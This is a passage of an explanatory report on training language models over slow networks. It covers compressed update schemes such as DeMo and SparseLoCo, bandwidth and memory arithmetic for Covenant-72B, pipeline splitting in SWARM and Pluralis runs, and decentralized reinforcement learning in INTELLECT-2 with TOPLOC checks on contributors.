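DeMo (Decoupled Momentum) also sends only the largest entries, but its workers exchange data after every training step. Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2024), in *DeMo*, start from the momentum of past gradients that many optimizers keep anyway. In each step:

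1. Every worker adds its new gradient to its own momentum, without exchanging gradients.
2. It cuts the momentum into blocks of 64 by 64 entries and applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites each block as a sum of wave patterns.
3. It sends the k strongest patterns of each block and subtracts some or all of what it sent from its momentum.
4. The workers add up the patterns they receive and convert them back. Every parameter then moves by a fixed amount, up or down depending on the sign of the result.

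DeMo uses its momentum as the error-feedback buffer, so it needs no extra memory for a separate one. Each worker sends only a few numbers, but the transform spreads the update over many parameters.

Peng and colleagues trained models of about 300 million and 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. For the larger model, each GPU sent 2,417 megabytes per step with standard data parallelism and 55 megabytes with DeMo at k = 16. DeMo's model scored slightly higher on all three benchmarks, but the standard runs used recommended learning rates. Peng and colleagues also ran a shorter test on the smaller model with a thoroughly tuned standard optimizer, and DeMo did worse after the same number of updates.

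They also report that DeMo beats DiLoCo when both methods reduce the received data equally, but Sarfi and colleagues found the opposite. The table shows their results for a 512-million-parameter model with eight replicas. Each total is the message size multiplied by the number of exchanges.

| Method | Entries sent | Exchanges | Size of one message | Total sent per replica | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
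| Data parallelism | 100% | 2,445 | 1,020 MB | 2,494 GB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo | 100% | 163 | 512 MB | 84 GB | 2.76 |
| DeMo | 0.78% | 2,445 | 10 MB | 24 GB | 2.83 |
| DeMo | 3.12% | 2,445 | 40 MB | 98 GB | 2.86 |
| SparseLoCo | 0.78% | 163 | 5.5 MB | 0.9 GB | 2.79 |
| SparseLoCo | 3.12% | 163 | 17 MB | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |

The second DeMo run sent more data per replica than the DiLoCo run and still ended with a higher loss. Each team's method performed better in that team's own test, so an independent group needs to confirm the ranking.

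How often computers exchange updates matters more on slow connections. Covenant-72B's peers computed for 20 minutes per round of 30 steps, or 40 seconds per step. If they had exchanged updates after every step, uploading even their heavily compressed messages would have taken longer than computing the step. Peng and colleagues intend DeMo mainly for a small number of data centers.

*Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization*, by Nedelkoski, Acker and colleagues, proposes combining DeMo's kind of compression with infrequent exchanges. The two don't necessarily work well together. In tests by Sarfi and colleagues, the cosine transform lowered DeMo's loss from 2.87 to 2.83 but raised SparseLoCo's from 2.72 to 2.75.

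### The size of one Covenant-72B update

Covenant-72B's peers sent 64 of the 4,096 entries in each chunk, or 1.56%. The size of an update follows from that:

- An uncompressed chunk has 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits.
- A compressed chunk has 64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits, 2 for each value and 12 for its position.
- The compression ratio is 131,072 / 896, or about 146.
- The model has 72,747,327,488 parameters, which fill 17,760,578 chunks.
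- At 896 bits per chunk, one peer's update has 15.9 billion bits, or about 2 gigabytes.

Positions take up six-sevenths of the update. In theory, 7.36 bits per position would be enough, reducing the update to 1.3 gigabytes. Lidin and colleagues report that approaching this limit slowed the system down too much, while Sarfi and colleagues describe a coding scheme that comes close to it with negligible overhead.

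Estimates of message size can be too low if they leave out the positions of the entries sent. Epoch AI calculates that INTELLECT-1's messages could have been eight times smaller with 4-bit values and only a quarter of the entries, but the receivers would also need to identify which entries were sent. If the sender marks them with one extra bit per parameter, the message averages 2 bits per parameter instead of INTELLECT-1's 8, making it four times smaller.

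Since Covenant-72B's peers exchanged updates only every 30 steps, each uploaded about 4,400 times less than with 32-bit data parallelism. They saved much less on downloads. INTELLECT-1's machines passed partial sums around a ring, so the traffic per machine hardly depended on how many took part. In Covenant-72B, each peer downloaded the separate updates of all the others and averaged them itself. With 20 peers, each downloads 19 updates, or 38 gigabytes, per round. With about 147 peers, each would download as much as one uncompressed update. Peng and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation for DeMo and Top-k methods in general. A central server could add up the updates and send out one combined version, but someone would have to run it.

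### Reported communication times

Sources disagree slightly about how long INTELLECT-1's exchanges took. The percentages below are the computing time divided by the total.

| Run | Source | Computing per round | Communication per round | Time spent computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, United States only | Jaghouar and colleagues | 38 min | 1.7 min (median) | 95.7% |
| INTELLECT-1, US and Europe | Jaghouar and colleagues | 38 min | 6.4 min (median) | 85.6% |
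| INTELLECT-1, three continents | Jaghouar and colleagues | 38 min | 7.8 min (median) | 83.0% |
| INTELLECT-1 | Epoch AI | 38 min | 7 min | 84% |
| INTELLECT-1 | Lidin and colleagues | 38 min | 8.3 min (average) | 82.1% |
| Covenant-72B | Lidin and colleagues | 20 min | 70 s | 94.5% |

Jaghouar and colleagues are inconsistent, giving 1 to 7 minutes in their introduction and about 10 minutes for global training in their description of the set-up. The 8.3 minutes could be a mean, which would be higher than the median because some exchanges took up to twice as long as usual. The differences barely affect the share of time spent computing.

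INTELLECT-1's times are plausible given its connections. At 8 bits per parameter, each update was 10 gigabytes, and in a ring each machine sends nearly twice that. Sending that much takes about 5 minutes at 500 megabits per second and 40 seconds at 4 gigabits per second, the ends of the range Jaghouar and colleagues give for their links. The slower medians also reflect unreliable lines and a private network that became a bottleneck between continents.

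#### Covenant-72B's 70 seconds

Lidin and colleagues report the 70 seconds for 20 peers whose connections did not exceed 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. At those speeds, the transfers should take far longer:

- Uploading one update takes 15,900 megabits / 110, or about 145 seconds.
- Downloading 19 updates takes 19 × 15,900 megabits / 500, or about 605 seconds.

Even if both happened at once, a round would need 10 minutes of communication, or 12.5 minutes if they happened one after the other. The 70 seconds also have to cover compression and the outer step. On average, only 16.9 peers contributed to a round, but the downloads would still take more than eight minutes.

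Sarfi and colleagues measured a figure of 70 seconds in a test with a 70-billion-parameter model and 20 peers. The test machine's speed never exceeded 500 megabits per second for downloads or 110 for uploads. If these were peak speeds, the average speeds were lower and the mismatch with the 70-second figure is even larger. More efficient coding of the positions would not resolve the mismatch, because uploading would still take 97 seconds.

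The gap may come from a mix-up between bits and bytes. At 110 megabytes per second for uploads and 500 for downloads, the upload would take 18 seconds and the downloads 76, much closer to the reported time. The same mix-up could help explain another figure from the project, 12 seconds for an 8-billion-parameter model with 15 peers. If that run used the same compression, its transfers would take 65 seconds at the stated speeds and 8 seconds if those speeds were in megabytes. But this is a guess, since both papers use megabits throughout and neither explains the gap. The test with the larger model might also have used smaller updates, though each peer could then have sent only about seven values per chunk instead of 64.

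If the 70-second measurement is correct, as it may well be, the connections must have been faster than stated. Downloading 19 updates in that time requires 4.3 gigabits per second, which is realistic for a data center but far beyond a typical home connection. At the stated speeds, peers would have spent roughly 62% to 66% of their time computing instead of 94.5%.

### What compression costs in quality

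Sarfi and colleagues varied the number of replicas, the steps between exchanges and the share of entries sent, all with a 512-million-parameter model. Data parallelism reached a loss of 2.69. The last column shows the setting that Covenant-72B later used.

| Steps between exchanges | Replicas | DiLoCo | SparseLoCo, best share of entries | SparseLoCo, 1.56% of entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 8 | 2.76 | 2.70 (3.12%) | 2.74 |
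| 15 | 16 | 2.77 | 2.74 (3.12%) | 2.76 |
| 15 | 32 | 2.82 | 2.77 (3.12%) | 2.79 |
| 50 | 8 | 2.81 | 2.78 (12.5%) | 2.89 |
| 50 | 16 | 2.87 | 2.80 (12.5%) | 2.92 |
| 50 | 32 | 2.93 | 2.88 (6.25%) | 3.00 |
| 100 | 8 | 2.87 | 2.82 (25%) | 3.02 |
| 100 | 16 | 2.94 | 2.88 (12.5%) | 3.06 |
| 100 | 32 | 3.05 | 3.02 (12.5%) | 3.21 |

When the share of entries it sends is well chosen, SparseLoCo beats DiLoCo in every row while sending much less data. Part of this advantage may come from picking the best of several settings after the fact. Compression also does not stop the loss from rising as replicas are added, since both methods have a higher loss with 32 replicas than with 8.

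The savings from rare exchanges and small messages partly offset each other, because peers that train alone for longer need to send more of each update. The best share of entries to send rises from about 3% with 15 steps between exchanges to between 12.5% and 25% with 100. At 1.56%, SparseLoCo performs slightly better than DiLoCo with 15 steps and clearly worse with 50. Covenant-72B used 30 steps, so its developers probably gave up some quality for smaller messages. The table isn't enough to estimate how much, because Covenant-72B was about 140 times larger than the model tested there.

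The largest controlled comparison used 2 billion parameters, 16 replicas and 50 steps between exchanges. Data parallelism reached a loss of 2.34, SparseLoCo reached 2.36 while sending 6.25% of the entries in each update, and DiLoCo reached 2.37. No such comparison exists for Covenant-72B. Sarfi and colleagues, several of whom work for the company behind the run, say that it was not practical to train a second model of that size on the same text in a data center.

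There is even less evidence on combining these methods. Sarfi and colleagues combined SparseLoCo with Streaming DiLoCo's fragments for a 1-billion-parameter model with eight replicas. The loss stayed at 2.51, and the largest single transfer fell from 35 megabytes to 12. In the 72-billion-parameter run, the chips still sat idle during each exchange. Sarfi and colleagues also tested SparseLoCo on a mixture-of-experts model, which like DeepSeek-V3 uses only some of its parameters for each token. Its loss was within 0.002 of data parallelism's, but the model had only 645 million parameters. An earlier method, CocktailSGD, combined quantization and sparsification for models of up to 20 billion parameters, but only to fine-tune pretrained models. Epoch AI expects some of the untested combinations to fail at larger scale, but enough to work that bandwidth won't limit decentralized training anytime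 soon.

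## Splitting a model that is too large for one contributor

DiLoCo and SparseLoCo reduce traffic between replicas, but every participant still has to hold and train a complete replica. Training takes several times as much memory as running the finished model, and few home computers have enough.

### The memory a replica needs

A common rule of thumb is that training takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter. With 32-bit numbers, each parameter takes 4 bytes, its gradient takes another 4, and the two running averages that AdamW keeps for it take 8. Doing part of the arithmetic in 16 bits usually leaves the total unchanged, because the software keeps an extra 32-bit copy of each parameter. Figures from the company Pluralis fit the rule. In *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, Snewin puts one layer of a 7.5-billion-parameter model at 2.4 gigabytes of parameters and optimizer data, plus about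 800 megabytes of gradients. At 4 bytes per gradient entry, the layer has about 200 million parameters, so the total of about 3.2 gigabytes works out to 16 bytes per parameter.

By this rule, the 72.7 billion parameters of Covenant-72B need about 1,160 gigabytes. An NVIDIA B200 has about 180 gigabytes of memory, so eight of them have 1,440, which is why the organizers expected each peer to have at least eight. The remaining 280 gigabytes leave limited room for the intermediate results that training also has to store.

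A gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory, such as NVIDIA's RTX 4090, can train a model of about 1.5 billion parameters. One replica of Covenant-72B would fill 49 such cards. Owners can train larger models by moving data to the computer's ordinary memory. Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023) tested this method in *SWARM Parallelism* on just four layers as wide as those of OpenAI's GPT-3. It needed up to 190 gigabytes of ordinary memory and took 273 minutes per batch, compared with 168 when the machines split the layers among themselves. With layers a third as wide, using ordinary memory was faster than splitting the layers.

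*Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) concludes that a project open to individuals has to divide the model itself. Single layers are small enough for individual contributors to train. In *Decentralized Training Looms* (2024), Long estimates that one layer of Meta's Llama 3 70B takes up about 2 gigabytes in 16-bit form. That is about a billion parameters, which need about 16 gigabytes during training and so fit on a 24-gigabyte card.

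### Passing data along a pipeline

In pipeline parallelism, each machine holds one stage, a group of successive layers. A training step works like this:

1. The first machine runs a small batch of text through its layers. It sends the results, called activations, to the machine with the next stage.
2. Each machine does the same with what it receives, and the last one computes the loss.
3. The last machine works out the gradients for its own parameters. It sends back a different gradient, which shows how the loss would change if the activations it received had been different.
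4. Each earlier machine uses that gradient to calculate its own, and passes one back in turn.
5. After enough batches, every machine updates its own layers.

Several small batches move through the pipeline at once, since otherwise all machines but one would be idle.

The traffic consists of activations and their gradients, so it grows with the number of tokens. In Pluralis-8B, which Pluralis trained with volunteers in 2026, each token has 5,120 activations at a stage boundary. At 32 bits per number, a sequence of 4,096 tokens is 671 megabits of activations. Sending them over a 200-megabit-per-second line takes 3.4 seconds, while a typical contributor's machine needed about 0.28 seconds to process the sequence.

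Training separately for long stretches can't solve this problem, because a machine that holds only the middle layers has nothing to work on until the previous stage sends its output. Activations are also harder to compress than pseudo-gradients, because an error in them passes through all later layers and can grow on the way, while an error in one pseudo-gradient slightly distorts one update. In *Subspace Networks*, Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025) tried to compress the activations of an eight-layer model 100-fold by keeping only the largest entries or by a low-rank approximation, and training failed to converge. Quantization also failed, and it can shrink 16-bit numbers at most 16-fold.

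### SWARM and the square-cube law

A fixed pipeline is as slow as its slowest machine and stops when any machine leaves. SWARM avoids this by giving each stage to several machines and choosing a new route for every small batch.

Programs called trainers, which need no GPU, route the batches. Each trainer adds up the processing time of the work it has sent to each machine, then sends the next batch to the machine with the lowest total. If machine A needs one second per batch and machine B needs two, A receives twice as many batches. When a machine fails to respond, the trainer stops using it for a while and sends the batch to another machine with the same layers. Training can continue as long as each stage has at least one working machine.

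Machines can also change stages to rebalance the load. Every five minutes, a machine from the least busy stage downloads the busiest stage's parameters and joins that stage. Ryabinin and colleagues simulated this using 32 hours of real machine arrivals and departures. By the last hour, training with rebalancing had slowed to 89% of the best possible speed, and training without it had slowed to 45%.

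SWARM also benefits from what Ryabinin and colleagues call the square-cube law. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes on the order of n³ operations but produces only n² numbers to send. Doubling a model's width therefore doubles the computation per number sent.

A language model's width is the number of activations per token. A standard layer of width d has about 12d² parameters, and the forward pass takes 2 FLOP per parameter. The table compares two of the widths that Ryabinin and colleagues tested, with one layer per machine and links of 500 megabits per second.

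| | Width 4,096 | Width 12,288 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters per layer | 201 million | 1.81 billion | 9× |
| Forward computation per token | 403 million FLOP | 3.62 billion FLOP | 9× |
| Activations sent per token | 4,096 | 12,288 | 3× |
| FLOP per activation sent | 98,000 | 295,000 | 3× |
| Measured GPU use, no added delay | 32% | 82% | |
| Measured GPU use, 100 ms delay | 15% | 60% | |

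The measurements fit the law reasonably well. For a GPU that is busy 32% of the time, tripling the computation per transfer should raise that figure to 59% if the GPU always waits for transfers to finish, or to 96% if it computes during them. The measured figure, 82%, is between the two.

But wide layers take more memory. By the 16-byte rule, a single layer of width 12,288 needs 29 gigabytes, too much for a 24-gigabyte card unless some of the data is kept in the computer's main memory. Faster chips also reduce the benefit of wide layers, since they finish computing sooner and leave less computing time to overlap with the transfer.

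For their largest test, Ryabinin and colleagues trained a model for about four weeks on 400 cloud machines, each with one T4, a low-power data center GPU. The cloud provider could take any of the machines away at any time. The model's loss followed a similar curve to that of a data-parallel run on 128 much faster A100 chips. But the model was unusual in that it reused the same parameters for 16 layers at a time, so it had only 1 billion parameters but took as much computing as a model with 13 billion. In a separate speed test, the T4 machines processed 17.6 samples per second with this design, close to the 19.2 possible on a perfect network. With ordinary layers, they processed 8.8 out of a possible 19.3.

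### Protocol Models

Ryabinin and colleagues compressed activations to 8 bits, which shrinks them by a factor of four at most. Pluralis claims a factor of up to 100 with a method it calls Protocol Models or subspace networks.

A language model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the model's width. Each layer adds to this vector, normally in any direction. Ramasinghe and colleagues restrict all layers to combinations of the same few fixed directions, which span a small subspace. The sender then only has to transmit how far the vector has moved along each direction.

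In a model of width 3 whose layers may only add multiples of (0.6, 0.8, 0), a token might start as (1, 2, 3), which every machine can look up in a table. The first stage adds 5 times the permitted vector, which is (3, 4, 0), giving (4, 6, 3). Its machine sends only the number 5 to the next machine, which looks up (1, 2, 3), adds 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0), and gets exactly (4, 6, 3).

With 40 directions and a width of 4,096, a machine sends 40 numbers per token instead of 4,096. Gradients sent back are compressed by the same factor. Every 500 steps or so, the software adjusts the directions slightly to fit the gradients better.

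The compression is lossless in transfer, as Ramasinghe and colleagues say, but the restriction changes the model because its layers can write to only about 1% of the available dimensions. They argue that this does little harm because the relevant parts of ordinary models also move toward a small subspace during training. In one test, a 640-million-parameter model trained on about 12 billion tokens reached a perplexity of 12.53 with the restriction and 12.61 without it.

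The largest test trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 64 L4 chips, which are modest data center GPUs. The machines were spread over four cloud regions in North America, Europe and Asia, with links of 60 to 350 megabits per second. With compression, training was about as fast as on machines in a single region with links of at least 16 gigabits per second. Training across the four regions without compression was 13 times slower.

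Pluralis employees ran these tests on machines they controlled. Snewin says others have replicated the method at 1 billion parameters. *ResBM* (2026) presents a competing design for pipelines over slow links, and its developers are building it into a decentralized training system called IOTA.

### The two volunteer runs

Pluralis has tested the method in two public runs, Node-0 and Pluralis-8B. All results below come from the company. Each average speed is the number of tokens divided by the length of the run.

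| | Node-0 | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7.5 billion | 8.6 billion |
| Length of run | over 3 weeks | 40 days |
| Training tokens | 36 billion | 500 billion |
| Average speed, tokens per second | at most 20,000 | 145,000 |
| Final training loss | 2.75 | 2.41 |

#### Node-0

Node-0 had 303 active participants and more than 1,700 consumer GPUs. Many of the connections were slower than 100 megabits per second. Snewin reports that the loss tracked that of a centralized run. But the model was trained on about five tokens per parameter, only a quarter of what the usual rule for efficient training recommends.

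The weakest point was gradient averaging, which machines holding the same layers had to do after every step. Machines often dropped out during it, and some reached only 10% of their peers. Pluralis therefore let training continue with incomplete averages, and averaged some of the parameters every five steps to reduce the differences between copies.

Slow machines that kept joining and leaving also held up the whole run, because SWARM's routing sent work to new machines first to measure their speed. Pluralis moved new machines to the back of the queue.

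#### Pluralis-8B

For the second run, Pluralis stopped averaging gradients. Each machine updated its own copy of a stage. Every 20 steps, the machines with copies of the same stage averaged 5% of their parameters in the background, so each parameter was averaged once every 400 steps.

Contributors had better hardware than most homes do. *Agora* lists entry requirements of 24 gigabytes of GPU memory, 80 gigabytes of RAM, a download speed of 200 megabits per second and a delay of at most 80 milliseconds. Just over half of the contributors had an RTX 4090 or 5090. The median contributor had 504 gigabytes of RAM and downloaded at 703 megabits per second, which suggests that many of the machines were workstations or rented servers.

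At most about 60 of the 330 contributor machines took part at any one time. Contributors could join only the five middle stages. Pluralis ran the first and last stages alone and had four machines in each middle stage. During the fastest part of the run, the first and last stages accounted for 30% of the pooled computing capacity. If Pluralis's machines in the middle stages were as powerful as its machines in the first and last stages, the company supplied about 56% of the total and volunteers supplied the rest.

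The run settled at about 170,000 tokens per second. Pluralis estimates that, relative to the theoretical speed of the chips, the run was 63% as efficient as an H100 cluster training a similar model. Contributors' GPUs were busy less than half the time in most stages. With compression, a transfer should take about 0.03 seconds at 200 megabits per second, but the median wait was 0.14 seconds, so bandwidth was no longer the main problem. *Agora* attributes the longer wait to network latency and differences between GPUs.

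Contributors' machines often missed part of an averaging round. Around step 40,000 a large group of them left at once and the loss rose, but it recovered within a few thousand steps.

Pluralis compared the loss with that of a centralized run, which had a slightly lower loss until it stopped after 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. The centralized model had the same restricted layers and the same sparse averaging, so the comparison measures only the harm done by unreliable machines and connections. It doesn't show how much better an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model would have been. The final loss is also hard to compare with other models' because training ended early. Pluralis had set the learning rate to decline over 154,900 steps, enough for about 1.3 trillion tokens, and stopped well before the low rates at which loss usually drops further.

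*Agora* argues that larger models will be easier to train this way. It extends the square-cube law to delay, reasoning that a fixed wait matters less when each machine has more computing to do. It also notes that if a larger model needs more stages, each batch has to make more trips over the internet. Pluralis has not yet tested the argument with a model larger than 8.6 billion parameters.

### Putting experts on different machines

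Mixture-of-experts models can also be split within a layer. A mixture-of-experts layer contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Different machines can hold different experts. The token's activations go to the machines that hold the chosen experts, and those machines send back the results.

No machine has to hold a whole layer, and the run can continue after losing a machine if the router can choose other experts. Long points out that some developers deliberately switch off experts at random during training, and that machines leaving a volunteer run would have the same effect.

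Splitting a model by its experts means that tokens have to travel out and back in every layer that has experts. A pipeline needs far fewer trips, since Pluralis-8B has 32 layers but only six boundaries between pipeline stages. Even inside its own cluster, DeepSeek limited the number of servers each token may visit. According to Ryabinin and colleagues, an earlier method for training experts on unreliable machines needed at least 1 gigabit per second. For volunteers with ordinary connections, a pipeline is better tested than splitting by experts.

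### Can a model exist that nobody holds?

Pluralis wants to use splitting to change who owns a model. People can run an open-weight model without paying those who trained it. If each contributor held only one stage, users would have to go through the contributors, who could charge for access and share the income. *Agora* presents this as a way to pay for open participation and claims that "no single party ever possesses the full weights".

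The volunteers who helped train Pluralis-8B could not assemble the complete model, but Pluralis could at any time, because it had machines in every stage and saved the parameters to its own cloud storage every 500 steps. *Agora* says that the run was not decentralized and depended on Pluralis's machines.

Splitting a model also does not keep it secret. Many machines hold copies of each stage, so one willing person per stage could together leak the whole model. In Pluralis-8B, someone with a machine in each of the five middle stages could have collected 20 of the 32 layers. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a Pluralis method intended to make it impossible to extract usable weights. The published configuration of Pluralis-8B does not include this method, so the public run is not evidence that it works.

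If it did work, no one could release the weights on their own, and the model would be usable only while contributors kept their machines running. Answers would be slow because generating each token would mean passing data through all seven stages. At the median delay of 28 milliseconds, the network alone would add about 0.2 seconds per token. It would also be hard for any one party to withdraw the model, the "no-off problem" in the title of the 2024 paper.

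## Reinforcement learning across a network

The methods described so far are for pre-training, in which a model learns to predict existing text. Developers usually then train the model further by reinforcement learning (RL), in which it attempts problems and learns from its own attempts. RL suits slow connections better than pre-training because most of the machine time is spent generating attempts, and the machines doing this don't need to exchange data with one another.

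### Learning from scored attempts

A rollout is one attempt, including all the reasoning the model writes down on the way to its answer. In GRPO, a widely used form of RL, a training step works like this:

1. The model generates several rollouts for the same problem.
2. A program scores each one. For a math problem, the score might be 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The software compares each score with the group's average. The difference is the rollout's advantage.
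4. An update makes the tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage more likely, and those in rollouts with a negative advantage less likely.

If 4 of 16 rollouts are correct, the average score is 0.25. Each correct rollout then has an advantage of 0.75, and each wrong one has −0.25.

Epoch AI concludes that generation takes more GPU time than the backward pass, although training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating it. A model generates its tokens one after another, and the chip has to read the parameters from memory again for each one, so its arithmetic units are idle for much of that time. In training, the chip can process all the tokens of a finished rollout together.

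Generation also needs less memory than training. At 16 bits per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter model takes up 64 gigabytes, while training it takes about 510 gigabytes by the 16-byte rule. Even 64 gigabytes is too much for a single gaming card, so a contributor needs several cards or has to split the model with others in a pipeline. Prime Intellect used such a pipeline in SYNTHETIC-2, a project that generated training data on scattered machines.

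### Generating with an outdated model

In synchronous RL, the generating machines wait during each update, and the training machines wait for the next rollouts. Asynchronous RL lets both work at once by training on rollouts from a slightly older version of the model.

Asynchronous training helps even inside a single cluster, where synchronous training has to wait for the longest rollouts to finish. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an asynchronous system from the Chinese company Meituan that processed up to 2.12 times as much data as synchronous training in the same time, while the model learned equally well.

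Over the internet, each new version of the model also takes time to reach the generating machines, so their rollouts may be two or more steps out of date. In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) tested whether this harms training by repeating DeepScaleR, a known RL run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with delays of up to four steps. The model's scores followed the same upward curve as in synchronous training.

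But the test used a context of only 2,048 tokens, while INTELLECT-2 itself allowed 32,000. *AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) argues that delays of several steps reduce quality, and its system allows a delay of only one step. Settling the question would require a comparison on a large model with long rollouts.

### One step of INTELLECT-2

INTELLECT-2 was a permissionless RL run that Prime Intellect carried out in spring 2025. It started from QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. The training data consisted of 259,000 math problems and 26,000 programming tasks. Outsiders could generate rollouts, while a central cluster did the training:

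1. A contributor's machine asks a central server which training step still needs rollouts. A formula based on the machine's address and its number of earlier submissions determines which problems it gets, so it cannot pick easy ones.
2. The machine generates rollouts, scores them and uploads them with a proof that it used the right model.
3. Trusted validators check a sample of the uploads. If one fails, the contributor pays a penalty and has to leave the pool.
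4. The central cluster collects 4,096 accepted rollouts, 16 for each of 256 problems, and makes eight updates with 512 rollouts each.
5. The cluster sends the new parameters, 62 gigabytes in all, to relay servers. Contributors download them in pieces and can start before the relays have the complete file.

The score also depended on length. The prompt gave the model a target number of tokens to think for, and every token above or below that target lowered the score by 0.0003 points. With a target of 4,000 tokens, a correct answer of 5,000 tokens scored 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.

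Jaghouar and colleagues report the following times for their two main runs, in minutes:

| | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Target lengths, in tokens | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 |
| Sending the new parameters to all contributors | 14 | 14 |
| Collecting enough checked rollouts after that | 22 | 29 |
| Training on them | 22 | 21 |
| Total if nothing overlapped | 58 | 64 |

Because these stages overlapped, the central cluster was rarely idle in the run with short answers. Jaghouar and colleagues describe the overlap as nearly perfect in the run with long answers. If the contributors had worked on only one batch at a time, the cluster would have been idle for about 8 minutes per step.

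Contributors downloaded far more than they uploaded, which suits home connections. A rollout of 10,000 tokens is roughly 40 kilobytes of text, and its proof adds about 80 kilobytes. All 4,096 rollouts total about half a gigabyte across the whole pool, while each contributor had to download 62 gigabytes per step. At 300 megabits per second, about the median for US home lines, that download takes 28 minutes, longer than the cluster needed to produce the next version of the model. Download speeds in the run averaged 590 megabits per second.

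### Discarding uninformative rollouts

If all rollouts for a problem receive the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Before the run, Jaghouar and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model attempt each problem eight times to identify those that were too easy or too hard. In an earlier test, a model's scores barely improved on the full set of math problems but rose markedly on those it had solved between one and four times out of eight.

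During the run, the software also discarded groups with identical scores and requested more rollouts until it had a full batch. The cost of this depends on how difficult the problems are. If a model solves a problem with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that 16 attempts all get the same score is

p¹⁶ + (1 − p)¹⁶

Some reinforcement learning methods score a group of attempts at the same problem and compare each score with the group's average, so a group whose scores are all the same provides no training signal. If a model solves a problem with probability p and each group has 16 independent attempts marked right or wrong, the chance of identical scores is practically zero at p = 0.5. At p = 0.99 or p = 0.01 it is about 85%, so contributors would have to generate nearly seven groups for each useful one.

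Jaghouar and colleagues say in one passage that generation used 4.5 times as much compute as training, and in another that it used about 4 times as much. If these figures count arithmetic actually performed, contributors generated some 12 to 14 tokens for every token used in training, and the software discarded over 90% of what they generated. The figures may instead measure the capacity of the chips involved, much of which sits idle during generation. Either way, this compute is in addition to that used to train the base model, which matters for thresholds that count only pre-training, as a later section explains.

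### How TOPLOC checks a contributor's work

A dishonest contributor could save money by running a smaller model or using less precise numbers. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that lets someone else check for this at a fraction of the cost of the original work.

While generating text, the contributor's software saves a fingerprint of the model's activations after every 32 tokens. It takes the 128 largest values from the final layer and encodes them, together with their positions, as a polynomial with 128 coefficients. Each coefficient takes two bytes, and a number needed to decode the positions takes two more, so each fingerprint is 258 bytes long. Producing the fingerprints slowed generation in INTELLECT-2 by about 1%.

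The validator feeds the finished text through the correct model and compares the resulting activations with the fingerprint. Since all the tokens are already there, the model can process them in one pass, up to 100 times faster than the contributor generated them.

TOPLOC allows for small differences because different GPUs round numbers differently. It uses only the largest activations, which rounding affects least. Computers store each activation as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. In 16-bit calculations, the check fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ or if the mantissas differ too much on average. In tests on three models with 8 to 10 billion parameters, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or precision and raised no false alarms.

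The fingerprint proves only that the right model processed the text. A contributor could generate an answer with a small model and then run the large model over it once to get valid fingerprints. Validators therefore also check the probability that the large model assigns to each token, because text from a smaller model contains too many tokens to which the large one assigns a low probability. To catch contributors who cut answers short, validators check that each rollout either reaches the maximum length or ends where the model gave stopping a probability of at least 10%.

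Scores seem to be less well protected. Contributors' machines calculated them, and the checks that Jaghouar and colleagues list require only that scores fall within a permitted range, so a wrong answer reported as correct might pass. The next section covers the separate problem of checking pseudo-gradients in pre-training.

### Disputed gains

Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote during the run that loose federations pooling their computers could become a new type of AI developer if models like INTELLECT-2 turned out to be good. The scores that Jaghouar and colleagues published show only small improvements over the base model:

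| Benchmark | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition math) | 76.6 | 78.8 | +2.2 |
| AIME 2025 (competition math) | 64.8 | 64.9 | +0.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 | +1.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 66.3 | 66.8 | +0.5 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 | −1.9 |

AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so the largest gain is equivalent to less than one question. Such small differences can be unreliable. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine smaller models 20 times each on the same benchmarks, changing only the random seed, and the scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points. Changing the hardware shifted some AIME scores by up to 8%. Prompts also affect scores, and INTELLECT-2's prompts included an instruction to think for 10,000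 tokens, while QwQ-32B's did not.

Kryś and colleagues write that INTELLECT-2 seems to perform worse than its base model, citing a paper by Hochlehnert and colleagues. That paper's main results table covers models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters but not INTELLECT-2, so the claim may rest on the paper's online leaderboard. Kryś and colleagues leave open whether the cause is decentralized training or a more general weakness of RL.

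Several possible explanations for these results are unrelated to the network. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2 Release* (2025) notes that QwQ-32B had already been through extensive RL, which left little room for improvement. That earlier training may also have made the model unstable. In preliminary tests, QwQ-32B became unstable sooner than another model built on the same pre-trained model, and Jaghouar and colleagues had to limit the size of updates to keep training from collapsing. Training only on math and programming probably lowered the IFEval score.

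The length targets may have held back accuracy too. INTELLECT-2 took them from a method called L1, and Hochlehnert and colleagues found that neither of two L1 models beat the model it started from. They tested nine RL-trained versions of one 1.5-billion-parameter model, and only DeepScaleR was clearly better than the original across benchmarks, so disappointing gains were common in RL at the time. Jaghouar and colleagues had repeated the DeepScaleR run with delays and found no loss in training scores, which is some evidence against blaming asynchrony. A centralized run with INTELLECT-2's data and settings would be a much better test.

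### Later runs and smaller downloads

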